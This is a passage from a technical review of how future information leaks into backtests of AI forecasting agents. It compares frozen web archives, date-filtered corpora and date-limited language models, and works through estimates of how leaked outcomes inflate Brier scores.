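FutureSearch tried to avoid the problem by copying web pages before anyone knew the outcome. *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark with tens of thousands of stored pages for each question. FutureSearch captured these pages when it created the questions, as *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the second edition, BTF-2, explains. Because the test relies on the capture date, a false publication date on a stored page does no harm.

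The search tool, RetroSearch, is the weak point. FutureSearch says that each query first goes to a live Google search. RetroSearch looks up the results among its stored pages and in other archives, then drops any page missing from its own database. A small language model writes new preview snippets from the page text, because Google's snippets could contain later news. The forecaster sees what looks like an ordinary results page.

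The text is frozen, but the results appear in the order Google ranks them on the day of the test. El Lahib and colleagues note that FutureSearch acknowledges this possible bias. It should be smaller than in an ordinary date-filtered search, because Google's ranking can only reorder pages that FutureSearch's agents had already chosen without hindsight.

The BTF-2 results allow a rough check on the size of this bias. Liptay and colleagues tested four models in two ways, either letting each model do its own research through RetroSearch or giving it a summary that another agent had written from the live web while the question was still open. If hindsight in the ranking revealed much about the answers, all four models should have done better with RetroSearch.

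| Model | Brier score with own research | Brier score with the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.163 |

Only Claude Opus 4.6 gained much. Liptay and colleagues attribute this to better research, which seems more plausible than a leak that helped only one model. The comparison is imperfect because a good summary could hide a small benefit from the ranking. Wildman and colleagues also found that results on their archive were comparable to those of forecasts made with the live internet on questions that were still open, which is further evidence against a large leak.

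BTF-2 also shows why the timing of capture matters: a page copied a few days too late can contain the answer, just as an edited page can. FutureSearch asked 1,499 questions in October 2025 and stored about 10,100 pages for each. Liptay and colleagues later removed 82 questions, some because the dates of writing, scraping and resolution were inconsistent, and others because the answer was already knowable when FutureSearch asked the question. The published dataset gives each question a start and end date for research and a simulated present date, so outsiders can check for inconsistent dates.

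A frozen archive doesn't stop a model from using what it learned in training. Liptay and colleagues suspected that Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data ran to January 2026, was using knowledge from after October 2025. FutureSearch faced the same concern with the third edition, BTF-3, whose 2,386 questions have as-of dates in late April or May 2026. Claude Opus 5, the second-best entry on its leaderboard, has a stated cutoff of May 2026.

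FutureSearch examined the questions on which Claude Opus 5 beat the other models by the most. Every important source Claude cited predated the as-of date, and a sample of its search queries contained no terms that became relevant only later. The queries matter because a model trained on text about an event can search for it by name, so hindsight can shape the research even when the archive contains nothing written after the as-of date.

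FutureSearch also found that the model's lead was no larger on questions that resolved just after May than on those that resolved six weeks later, and took this as a sign that the model had not memorized outcomes. This test works only if the training data end at about the stated cutoff, because a model trained on much later text could have learned both sets of outcomes. The model also failed to name the winner of any of five events held in May, which is better evidence.

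### Archives sorted by date afterwards

Capturing pages for every question takes substantial resources and has to start before the outcome occurs. Several newer benchmarks instead use a large existing collection stored by others and show the forecaster only the documents dated before the as-of date. The stored copies never change, but these benchmarks, like date-restricted search, need a date for every document.

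*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses CC-News, Common Crawl's separate collection of news articles. Its archive holds 18.8 million articles that the crawler fetched between March 2025 and May 2026. Its questions come from 1,568 events on the prediction market Polymarket. To date an article, the software reads the publication and modification dates in the page's code, ignores any year outside 2010 to 2030, and falls back on the time of the crawl. In the finished archive, 58.6% of articles are dated by publication, 28.3% by modification and 13.1% by crawl.

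Suppose a newspaper reports on 3 March that a minister may resign, adds on 9 March that she has resigned, and the crawler copies the page on 10 March. For a forecaster with an as-of date of 5 March, the added sentence leaks if the article is among the 58.6% with a publication date, or if it has a modification date that the newspaper failed to update. Only the crawl date reliably excludes the sentence. In all, publishers supply the dates for 86.9% of the articles.

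The archive cannot include any edit made after the 10 March crawl. The risk depends on the delay between publication and capture, which Forecast-Dojo does not report. If the crawler usually arrives within hours, few articles will have changed in a way that matters. Ye, Wang and colleagues could remove the risk entirely by using the crawl date that CC-News records for each article, though the forecaster would then see some news a little late.

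Removing duplicates could make the misdating problem worse. When several articles have nearly the same text, Forecast-Dojo keeps the one with the earliest date. This is sensible if the dates are right, but if one copy is dated too early, the rule keeps that copy and discards the correctly dated ones.

To guard against silent edits, Ye, Wang and colleagues also checked the articles' content. For each event, they retrieved 15 articles as of two days before the market closed, had Claude Opus 4.6 look for signs that the outcome had leaked, and dropped any event it flagged. They also allowed no forecasts in the last two days, when reports may already reveal the result and time zones can make the date ambiguous.

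This check is much less thorough than El Lahib and colleagues' audit, which read about 100 pages per question with a judge that had the answer. A forecasting agent in Forecast-Dojo can make up to 400 tool calls per forecast, so it may well find articles that the check didn't cover. The check also looks for leaks as of the last permitted day. In the example of the minister, a judge checking as of 20 March would accept an article edited on 9 March, but that article would still leak into a forecast made as of 5 March.

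Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026) also built the archive for *FutureSim* from CC-News, after finding problems with the date filter in Brave's search engine. FutureSim replays the first three months of 2026 one day at a time. Agents get 7.36 million articles in folders sorted by date and cannot access the internet or later folders. Goel and colleagues call the collection "reliably dated" and unaffected by future updates. It cannot contain anything that happened after the crawl. But agents see articles by publication date, so an edit made between publication and crawl could still reach them early, as in Forecast-Dojo.

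FutureSim is particularly sensitive to dating errors because a language model wrote its 330 questions from Al Jazeera articles in the same collection, so the collection contains an article that reports the answer to each question. If that article were dated even a week too early, an agent could find it by searching for the words of the question.

### Whether a Reddit dump fixes the text

*HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) uses Reddit because its monthly copies do not change after capture and because its users discuss events early and broadly. The archive combines 25 monthly copies of public Reddit, from January 2024 to January 2026, and contains about 221,000 posts and 18.1 million comments. Every search and lookup returns only items created strictly before the as-of date. The database itself enforces this rule, so a mistake by the agent can't bypass it.

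The text of an item may be newer than its creation time, because Reddit users can edit a post without changing that time. Ye, Dineen and colleagues describe the monthly copies as captured at posting time, which would rule this out, but their filters suggest otherwise. They removed items with a vote score below 5, posts with fewer than three comments, and anything deleted. A post has no comments when it first appears, so at least part of each record must have been captured later.

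The collectors may have saved the text immediately and added the votes later. If they saved both together, an author could have added "Update: it's official" before the save, and the post would still pass the date filter under its original time. The filter can't distinguish these cases because Hindcast stores each item's creation time but no capture or edit time. A monthly copy does guarantee that the text is no newer than the copy.

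The vote filter also introduces some hindsight. Readers may upvote a prediction after it comes true, and the filter would then keep that post while dropping equally confident ones that were wrong. The effect resembles the bias in Google's ranking, but it is probably small because the threshold is only 5 votes.

Ye, Dineen and colleagues ran one test that bears on leakage. They moved the as-of date to 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the way through each market's life and measured two models' accuracy at each point. The better model's accuracy with access to the archive rose only from 61.0% to 63.4%. If many Reddit posts had reported the outcome just before markets closed, accuracy should have jumped at the end. The test is weaker evidence about edited posts, which could raise accuracy at every point.

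Hindcast, FutureSim and Forecast-Dojo have one advantage over RetroSearch in how they rank documents. They use a Qwen3 embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings can be matched. The model dates from 2025, so knowledge of 2026 events can't influence its rankings for questions about that year. Paleka and colleagues recommended essentially this approach, using an older ranking model, and it has little downside when the questions are recent.

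### What the forecasts suggest about remaining leaks

The forecasts in Forecast-Dojo provide some evidence that these gaps did not often let agents read the outcome. All 12 models did worse than the market prices of the time. The best had a Brier score of 0.546 against the market's 0.498, on a version of the score that runs from 0 to 2. Agents that could often read the outcome would have beaten the market easily. The models' forecasts also improved as events went on, mostly at steps where a lot of new evidence had appeared, as one would expect if the date filter was holding back most later news.

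Leaks on a few questions could still distort a comparison between models. Liptay and colleagues say BTF-2 can detect differences of 0.004 in the Brier score. If a revealed answer improves a forecast's score by about 0.13, as in El Lahib and colleagues' experiment, leaks on 3% of questions would be enough to produce a difference of that size. Leaks would change the models' ranking only if they helped some models more than others, and a model that searches more thoroughly is more likely to find a leaked page.

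Some developers have gone back to live search. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) combines an offline archive with live results screened for later information. The three best agents scored slightly better than the market on 54 questions. That may be real skill, since the models are recent and the sample is small, but it could also result from the screen missing a few pages. Running the same agents on the same questions with and without the live results would help separate these explanations. El Lahib and colleagues did not test frozen archives, and nobody seems to have audited the archives described here in the same way.

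## Models trained only on text dated before a chosen day

Researchers can also use a date-limited model to check the dates on its training text. If all its documents come from before the cutoff, the model can predict later events but cannot have learned about them from that text. If it can name a law that nobody had proposed by the cutoff, some of the text was newer than its label, or later knowledge entered at another stage of training. Developers have built such models with cutoffs from 1875 to 2024. How well the cutoffs exclude later text depends mostly on which of a document's dates the developers used.

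### What talkie knew about the years after 1930

Levine and colleagues trained talkie-1930, a 13-billion-parameter model, on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. The text comes from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the 1931 cutoff because earlier works are out of copyright in the United States.

Almost all of this text existed only on paper until somebody scanned it decades later. The capture date can't be used as a filter, because a scan made in 2010 could show a book from 1890 or from 1990. The corpus relies on publication dates instead. Levine and colleagues knew those dates could be wrong, so they also built a classifier that looks for anachronistic sequences of words (n-grams) and used it to filter out whole documents. The phrase "Second World War", for example, would be an obvious anachronism. A classifier that judges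 whole documents may be more likely to miss a single modern footnote in a long Victorian book. Levine and colleagues give no error rate for the classifier.

Some later text clearly got into the training data. In an example in the post, the model was asked who was president in 1936 and which important laws he signed. It named Franklin Roosevelt and listed the National Recovery Act, the Agricultural Adjustment Act and the Emergency Banking Act. It dated two of these laws to 1935, although Congress passed all three in 1933. A model trained without later text might have named Roosevelt, who was already governor of New York in 1930, but could hardly have named the three laws. The post's caption attributes this answer to the 13-billion-parameter model, while its main text attributes it to an earlier version with 7 billion. According to the main text, the larger model can also give some details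 of the Second World War and its aftermath, including the United Nations and the division of Germany, so the leaked text must run to at least 1945.

Levine and colleagues do not trace the Roosevelt answer to a document, so it could come from either of the causes they name, faulty dates or later insertions in old texts. The model's knowledge of several laws by name seems more likely to come from whole misdated documents than from a few footnotes added later, but that is only a guess.

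Transcribing old books is also a problem. Models that Levine and colleagues trained on books transcribed by conventional software learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same books. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer AI systems read scans more accurately but tend to insert modern facts, so developers currently have to choose between text with many errors and text that may contain leaks. The talkie team is therefore building its own transcription system for historical text.

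The team also measured talkie's surprise at nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*, using bits per byte, a measure closely related to perplexity. Surprise rose after 1930, most noticeably for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. The curve confirms that the cutoff roughly worked, but it does not reveal the model's knowledge of the United Nations.

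The same post describes models of this kind as "contamination-free by construction". This is accurate enough for the post's experiment on whether talkie can learn to write Python, because a misdated book about the New Deal contains no Python code. It would be a poor assumption for a test of whether talkie can forecast the 1930s, because the same book could reveal the events being forecast.

In late May 2026, talkie's Hugging Face page listed three 13-billion-parameter models: the base model, a chat version and a comparison model trained on the modern web. Levine and colleagues had planned a larger model for that summer and better leak detection for future versions. Neither seems to have been publicly released so far.

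### A series dated by its first volume

*A Language Model from 1913* describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on 54 billion tokens of text dated from 1700 to 1913. Nearly 98% of the text comes from Harvard Library's scanned books. The talkie team used a classifier to reject documents, whereas TypewriterLM's developers relied on rules that delete particular kinds of line, including library stamps, web addresses, publishers' addresses, prices and editors' credits. TypewriterLM's developers also built its token vocabulary from the historical corpus alone, so none of the tokens were chosen to suit modern words.

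None of these rules would catch a modern document with an old date, and the corpus contained some. The developers had selected Harvard's volumes by the "primary date" in the catalogue. For an ordinary book this is the year of printing, but for a journal or annual report it can be the year the series began. TypewriterLM had learned that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, and its developers found a likely source in *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that started in 1882. An earlier version of the model had learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The probable source was a volume of the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which the catalogue dates to 1789.

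The catalogue correctly gave the years those series began, but the developers used those dates to exclude later text, which a start date can't do. The same problem occurs on the web when a page keeps its first publication date through years of edits. The series are the clearest case of misdated text reaching a model's answers, because the developers traced the error from answer to document to date field.

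They also ran a larger test that included talkie. They took 2,344 events from Wikipedia's century timelines, dropped those whose descriptions contained a year, and kept the 1,744 that Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite could date and explain. Each historical model received a description of each event and had to explain the event and give its year. The strict standard required the right year and some correct information beyond the description. The relaxed standard did not require the right year.

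| Model | Events before the cutoff, strict | Relaxed | Events after the cutoff, strict | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, base | 2.9% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| talkie, chat version | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, base | 0.9% | 6.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM, larger instruction set | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The models scored very low on later events, but they also failed on most events that they were supposed to know, so TypewriterLM's 0.6% for later events should be compared with its 20.3% for earlier ones. If it could recall a leaked event as easily as an earlier one, the ratio would suggest that its training text covers about 3% of the later events. The true share could be higher, because a leaked event probably appears in far fewer documents and is harder to recall, or lower, because the relaxed standard gives credit for lucky guesses.

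The test missed a leak that talkie's developers had already reported. In the published run, the chat version got none of the 1,025 events after 1930 fully right, but in a previous run it had correctly dated the start of the New Deal to 1933.

### Which date FineWeb records

Because a crawler may have copied a web page soon after its publication, developers of web-era models can filter by either the publisher's date or the date of the copy. Developers of historical models don't have this choice.

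He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, selected training text by publication date. They built ChronoBERT, which fills in missing words, and ChronoGPT, which continues a text, with a version of each for every year from 1999 to 2024. They trained the first versions on 7 billion tokens of web pages, news and scientific papers dated before 2000. Each later version continued from the previous one with another year of text, which from 2013 included pages from Common Crawl. Because the versions build on each other, a page from 2008 misdated to 1998 would affect every version, and would expose those for 1999 to 2007 to information from after their cutoff dates.

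*DatedGPT* presents twelve separate models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, the more educational part of FineWeb. *DatedGPT* describes the text's dates as the times when Common Crawl fetched the pages, and acknowledges that a page fetched in 2015 may date from the 1990s.

Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, trained larger models on the full FineWeb collection, with up to 4 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. They fed the text to the model in date order and saved a copy of the model at the end of each year from 2013 to 2024. They describe FineWeb as "indexed by publication timestamp", which contradicts *DatedGPT*.

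*DatedGPT* is right about FineWeb's date field, and Kelly and colleagues have mislabelled it. Hugging Face, which created the dataset, defines the field in its *FineWeb Datasheet* as "crawl date (from Common Crawl)". The datasheet's example is a recipe for peanut-flavoured cream dated 15 October 2021, 21:20:12. The crawler fetched the recipe at that time, but the recipe itself may be older.

Kelly and colleagues' mistake makes the models safer than the paper implies. Publication dates would have put pages with later edits into the text for earlier years, whereas capture dates put each copy in the year the crawler fetched it. As long as the capture dates are right, as they appear to be for page text, misdated pages cannot leak later events into these models' pretraining. Such leaks would become possible again if someone took the paper's description at face value and replaced the capture dates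 with dates from the pages themselves.

FineWeb also keeps many earlier versions of pages that a capture-date filter might otherwise lose, because Hugging Face removed duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls. When it tried keeping only one copy per web address, 71.5% of the tokens disappeared, so most of the text comes from addresses that Common Crawl visited more than once. A model with a 2014 cutoff can therefore often be trained on the 2014 copy of a page that later changed.

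The date field is empty for the rows from an early 2013 crawl in the public preview of Hugging Face's *fineweb edu*. Their file names contain a time stamp from 16 May 2013, and *DatedGPT* needs only the year, which is in the crawl's name. One of those rows is a Florida newspaper's editorial from January 1990, so a new crawl can contain much older text.

Capture dates go back only to the start of the crawls. FineWeb starts in 2013, so nobody could use it to build ChronoGPT's 1999 version. For those early years, He and colleagues had to rely on publication dates. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, a later paper on ChronoGPT's chat versions, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that wrong recorded dates, such as those on scanned print, could let in later information.

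| Models | Source of dates | Further filter on the main training text | Test for later knowledge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | Publication date | Classifier for anachronistic word sequences | Questions, and surprise at historical events | Knows of Roosevelt's laws and the United Nations |
| TypewriterLM | Library catalogue's primary date | Rules that delete modern lines | 1,744 questions about events | Up to 0.6% of later events |
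| ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT | Publication date | Quality filter only | US presidents and six major events | No later event, and no president newly elected after the cutoff |
| DatedGPT | Capture date | Quality filter only | Perplexity on company headlines | Rises after each cutoff |
| Point-in-time models | Capture date, described as publication date | Quality filter only | None reported | – |

The quality filters in the last three rows also introduce a little hindsight. *DatedGPT* and He and colleagues' models both depend on the FineWeb-Edu filter, which Hugging Face trained on ratings by Llama 3, a model from 2024. Those ratings could favour pages on subjects that became important later. This resembles the bias in Google's ranking of old pages, but it is probably much weaker, because the filter rates a page's usefulness for teaching and not its match to a forecasting question.

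### Later knowledge in instruction data

After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further on *instruction data*, which pairs requests with good answers. Most instruction datasets are recent, and their answers come from people or AI models that know recent history. A model pretrained only on text from before 2000 would therefore learn about smartphones and COVID-19 from an ordinary instruction dataset.

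He and colleagues tried to screen out the modern examples by asking GPT-4.1 whether each one contained anything that was unavailable before 2000 or became important only afterwards. They kept an example only if GPT-4.1 found nothing and gave its verdict the maximum confidence score of 10. About 425,000 examples passed, and they used the same set for every version of ChronoGPT. This filter is strict, especially for the later versions, whose cutoffs allowed much more recent knowledge, but it still depends on GPT-4.1 rarely making mistakes. If one in 10,000 of the examples that passed had been misjudged, about 40 would contain later knowledge.

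Kelly and colleagues used a cheaper model, gpt-5-nano, and asked it a weaker question, whether an example stated facts that could become outdated. This removes "Joe Biden is president" but can keep permanent facts that are too new for the model. For example, they instructed gpt-5-nano to keep the statement that React 18, a tool for building websites released in 2022, introduced a feature called concurrent rendering. The instructions also approve a programming task that uses AWS Lambda, which Amazon launched in late 2014. A version with a 2013 cutoff could therefore learn about both.

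This probably does little harm when Kelly and colleagues predict stock returns from news, but it would matter more in a backtest about which programming tools would become popular. They write that they removed references to real events after the target cutoff, but the instructions they print don't mention a cutoff.

DatedGPT and TypewriterLM instead limited the words allowed in their question-and-answer data. DatedGPT had the AI model DeepSeek-V4-Pro turn documents from each year into questions and answers, using only words from the source document and a fixed list of function words such as pronouns and conjunctions. A script discarded any pair that broke this rule, which left about 60,000 pairs per year. TypewriterLM applied a similar rule to its answers and also required any number in an answer to appear in the source. Claude Opus wrote questions for the first 1,000 answers, and people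 checked those questions for knowledge from after the cutoff date. TypewriterLM's developers then trained their own 1913 model to write questions for nearly 288,000 more answers.

A check on words is much harder to get around by accident than an AI model's verdict, but *DatedGPT* goes too far in concluding that the remaining pairs contain no information beyond their sources. An article from October 2016 might report that Donald Trump had won the Republican nomination and was now behind in the presidential election. DeepSeek's training data includes the result of that election, so it could write "Trump won the presidential election." The sentence would pass the check because every word of it is in the article. Such errors are probably rare, since the model is told to stick to the document.

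Levine and colleagues began by making questions and answers from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge talkie's answers and trained talkie to produce the kind it rated higher. Next, they trained talkie on selected conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6. They admit that using modern models shapes talkie's behaviour anachronistically, and report that the 7-billion-parameter version came out of the process "speaking in listicles".

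A preference for lists doesn't help talkie forecast events, but it is harder to tell whether the conversations also taught it facts. In the test from *A Language Model from 1913*, talkie's relaxed score on later events rose from 0.3% in the base model to 0.9% in the chat version, a difference of about six events. Its score on earlier events rose much more, from 8.8% to 53.3%, so the more likely explanation is that the chat version is much better at expressing what the base model had already learned, including leaked information.

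### What a clean test can show

He and colleagues report the least sign of leakage. In their first paper, they asked ChronoBERT to fill in the president's name in a sentence about the inauguration after a given election. No version named a president first elected after its cutoff. In the second paper, they asked the chat versions of ChronoGPT to complete sentences about six major events, including the 2008 financial crisis, the COVID-19 pandemic and the release of ChatGPT. The models completed 76 of 80 correctly when the event fell before the cutoff, and none of 76 when it fell afterwards. He and colleagues conclude that their training text "contains no evidence of leakage".

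These results make a large leak of ordinary news unlikely. If a tenth of the text for 2005 had really come from 2010, the 2005 version would have read about the financial crisis thousands of times. A small leak is another matter, because these models often fail to recall things that they certainly read:

- ChronoBERT's 1999 version could not name Bill Clinton as the winner in 1992, and answered "Roosevelt". Its failure to name later presidents therefore means very little.
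- ChronoGPT's 2009 version trained on text from Barack Obama's first year in office, but it named George W. Bush as the president who took office that year. Every version from 2015 to 2024 made the same mistake.
- ChronoGPT's 2022 version did not know the name ChatGPT, although its text ran to the end of the year and ChatGPT appeared on 30 November.

If a month of real coverage did not teach the model the word "ChatGPT", a few misdated articles would not have done so either. The test also recorded only the model's most likely answer, so it would have missed a leak that made the right answer the second most likely.

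The 76 answers are also weaker evidence than their number suggests. If they were independent, zero failures would put the 95% upper limit on the true failure rate at about 4%. But they come from only six sentences, and each version of the model was built from the previous one, so the real upper limit is much higher.

A model can give a correct answer without a leak. He and colleagues found that ChronoBERT's 2020 version named Donald Trump as the winner of the 2024 election, which they attributed to the model's tendency to name recent or famous presidents. They are surely right, since Trump was the sitting president for almost all of the period its newest text covers. Obscure details that nobody could guess are much better evidence of a leak, so the names of the New Deal laws are stronger evidence than Roosevelt's name.

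Perplexity tests can miss small leaks. *DatedGPT* reports that each model's perplexity on company headlines starts to rise around its cutoff, and treats this as confirmation that the model has seen nothing later. The rise shows only that the model did not train on a large amount of later news, because a small leak would barely change it, as with the Wikipedia curves. talkie's curve also rose after its cutoff.

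Testing a model on famous events is an especially poor way to detect a leak that comes from a few documents. TypewriterLM learned about Czechoslovakia from the volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, and a test on presidents and financial crises would have missed that leak. Forecasting questions are often about similarly obscure matters, such as whether a minor treaty will pass or a company will meet a target, and the answer may appear in the corpus only on one misdated page.

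For DatedGPT and the base versions of the point-in-time models, the capture dates are better evidence than any of these tests because they exclude obscure later events as well as famous ones. ChronoGPT's early versions and the two historical models lack this protection. Their developers can show that large leaks are unlikely or, as with TypewriterLM, find individual leaks and correct the dates that caused them.

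## How much leaked knowledge inflates a forecasting score

A misdated page in a training corpus damages a forecasting test only if the model learns something from it that improves its forecasts. Researchers showed in 2024 that models draw on later text when they forecast past events. It took longer to measure how much this improves their Brier scores, and the best estimates come from experiments in which researchers planted the leaks themselves.

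### Early tests for memory of the future

Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, looked for predictions that required knowledge of later events. They took 1,000 corporate earnings calls from September to November 2019 and gave the opening of each to Llama 2, a Meta model with pretraining text up to September 2022. The prompt asked for the company's risks in 2020 and instructed the model to consider only information up to the call. "COVID-19", a term that did not exist at the time of the calls, still appeared in 6.8% of the answers. Without the instruction the share was 12.2%, so the instruction removed less than half of even these obvious leaks.

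Other leaks were harder to spot, because an answer that warns of a disease outbreak without naming COVID-19 looks like good judgement rather than memory. "Pandemic" or "disease outbreak" appeared in 8.0% of the answers about 2020, but in only 2.2% of the answers about 2019 when Sarkar and Vafa repeated the test with calls from autumn 2018.

Their second test used elections to the US House of Representatives from 2014 to 2022. Given biographies of the two leading candidates, Llama 2 picked the winner 70% to 80% of the time, even in races won by between 0.5% and 2%, which researchers usually treat as coin tosses. The biographies came from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of US politics, and a biography updated after the vote could mention the result. Unless the researchers removed such passages, some of that accuracy could come from misdated text in the prompt rather than the model's memory.

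Random guessing can also be the wrong benchmark. In their study of central bank documents, Arunkumar and colleagues gave models only a calendar quarter, such as the third quarter of 2014, and asked whether the first official estimate put US economic growth above or below 2%. They scored the answers by AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen strong quarter (above 2%) as more likely to be strong than a randomly chosen weak one. Seven modern open models scored between 0.66 and 0.83, which looks like clear evidence of memory when compared with the 0.5 expected from guessing.

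But ChronoGPT's 2011 version scored 0.64 on the same 100 quarters. Its training data could have covered some of the earlier quarters, but it still scored 0.60 on those from 2012 to 2024, which the data could not have covered. This is probably because a model that tends to answer "above" for certain dates scores well if growth happened to be strong then. A second test asked whether the Federal Reserve had raised or lowered interest rates on a given date. DatedGPT versions whose training data could not have included the answer scored 0.79. Arunkumar and colleagues could not explain this, so they drew no conclusion from the test.

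For the growth question, they compared the modern models with ChronoGPT, always using the version whose text ended the year before. Those versions scored 0.48 overall, and six of the seven modern models beat them by more than chance would explain. The comparison assumes that ChronoGPT's text contains no misdated articles, but a little of the 0.60 could come from such articles.

Remembering an outcome doesn't necessarily improve a forecast, either. Arunkumar and colleagues had language models read Federal Reserve documents, then fed the models' readings into a statistical model that estimates the current quarter's growth. With models that had trained on later text, the typical error was between 0.9% higher and 3.4% lower than with models that hadn't. But with 50 quarters of data, the comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 9% or more, so it could easily have missed a real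 benefit of 3%.

### Why the usual before-and-after check fails

Evaluators commonly check for leakage by comparing a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its training cutoff. If the model does much better on the earlier ones, they suspect that it remembers the outcomes. Zhang and Stadie argue that this check can't work because a backtest score mixes three things: skill at reasoning from the evidence, leaked knowledge of the outcome, and recency, which is the model's legitimate advantage in knowing more about the world close to its cutoff than a year later. Recency and leakage both raise scores on earlier questions.

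Researchers demonstrated the problem with questions from ForecastBench, which collects forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes. For each of five leading models, they kept only questions that resolved at least 30 days after the model's stated cutoff. This left between 332 and 767 questions per model, which they split at the median date. They then measured how much each forecast improved on the crowd's Brier score at the time. No model should have remembered any outcomes, so a working check for remembered outcomes would have found none.

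The test flagged GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5, which all did better on their earlier questions, by 0.044 to 0.061. The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, showed a gap of only 0.017, apparently because its late cutoff left a short period to compare. When Zhang and Stadie limited the comparison to that period, March to July 2026, for all five models, every gap was 0.017 or less.

The claim that the models could not have seen these outcomes depends on their stated cutoffs. Zhang and Stadie argue that the shrinking gaps support those dates, because a model trained on later text would have kept its gap. This support is limited, because such a model's gap could also shrink. If GPT-5.5, with a stated cutoff of December 2025, had also trained on some text from February 2026, the questions it could answer from memory would fall in its own test period but not in the common one, so its gap would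 still have shrunk. Recency is still the simpler explanation for a pattern that appears in four models, but later text could account for part of it.

They also prove that no analysis of the scores alone can solve the problem. Let *m* be the average Brier score measured on questions from before the cutoff, *m₀* the score the same model would have earned with legitimate knowledge only, and *L* the reduction due to leakage. Then

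m = m₀ − L.

After the cutoff, L is zero by assumption, so the evaluator observes m₀ directly. Before the cutoff, the evaluator observes only the difference, m = m₀ − L. A measured score of 0.10 could be a leak-free score of 0.10 with no inflation, or a leak-free score of 0.20 with 0.10 of inflation. Both cases would produce the same forecasts and outcomes, so the evaluator can't distinguish them by adding more questions. Since a Brier score can't exceed 1, L could be anything from 0 to 1 − m, which is 0.90 here.

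The range is this wide because the proof allows honest performance to vary over time in any way. An evaluator who assumes that an honest model does no worse than answering 50% every time could lower the top of the range to 0.15, but the range would still be far too wide to correct a score. The proof also implies that equal scores before and after the cutoff don't show that a backtest is free of leakage, because leakage may have offset harder questions in the earlier period.

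### What one leak is worth

Zhang and Stadie model a leak as something that pulls the forecast part of the way towards the outcome. If *h* is the honest forecast, *y* the outcome (1 or 0) and *w* the strength of the pull, the model's forecast becomes

p = (1 − w)·h + w·y.

With w = 0 the leak has no effect, and with w = 1 the model simply states the answer. The honest penalty is b₀ = (h − y)². The pull shrinks the distance to the outcome by a factor of 1 − w, so the new penalty is (1 − w)²·b₀, and the saving is

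b₀ − (1 − w)²·b₀ = b₀·w(2 − w).

Suppose a model would honestly give an event 40%, and the event happens.

| Pull w | Forecast | Penalty | Saving | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.176 | 0.184 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.36 | 100% |

If leaked text moves a model's forecast only halfway to the correct answer, from 40% to 70% for an event that happened, the model still gets three quarters of the Brier score improvement it would get from knowing the answer. A 70% forecast would not look suspicious, so a search for implausibly confident answers could miss most of the inflation.

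The improvement also depends heavily on b₀. If the forecast without the leak had been 95%, complete knowledge of the outcome would have improved the score by only 0.0025. Leaks therefore improve scores most on questions with surprising outcomes. The model doesn't include misleading leaks, such as an early report naming the wrong winner, which would push the forecast away from the outcome.

If one question in twenty has a leak like the one with w = 0.5, the average Brier score falls by 0.27 / 20 = 0.0135. This is a large difference on a forecasting leaderboard. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports ForecastBench scores of 0.117 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, and 0.102 for a preview of Grok 4.20 from a year later. The leak would lower the score by about 90% of that 0.015 improvement. The gap between the best model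 and superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, was then 0.017.

The gaps are smaller now. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. ForecastBench now ranks entries by a Brier Index. *The copier line*, an analysis of ForecastBench's market scores, calculates this index as (1 − √score) × 100. In mid-2026 Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* put superforecasters at 69.3 and the company's own model, in fourth place, at 67.7. That gap is about 0.010 on the Brier scale, so a gain of 0.0135 would have closed it.

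ForecastBench is safe from this kind of leak because it collects forecasts in advance. The comparison only shows how little leakage it would take to reorder the entries in a backtest. The assumed rate of one in twenty is modest for date-filtered search, where El Lahib and colleagues found an answer for 41% of the questions they audited. Nobody knows the rate for training corpora. The result also depends on how surprising the outcomes of the affected questions are. If forecasts made without the leak had given 80% to events that happened, the average score would fall by only 0.0015.

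### Two ways to estimate the inflation

Scores alone are not enough to estimate leakage, so Zhang and Stadie also use outside information, which for one of their estimators is the model's known cutoff. A model knows slightly less about the week after its cutoff than about the week before, so its performance without leaked knowledge should change gradually, while its memory of outcomes should stop abruptly at the cutoff. If the average penalty is 0.12 just before the cutoff and 0.15 just after, the estimated leakage is the difference, 0.03.

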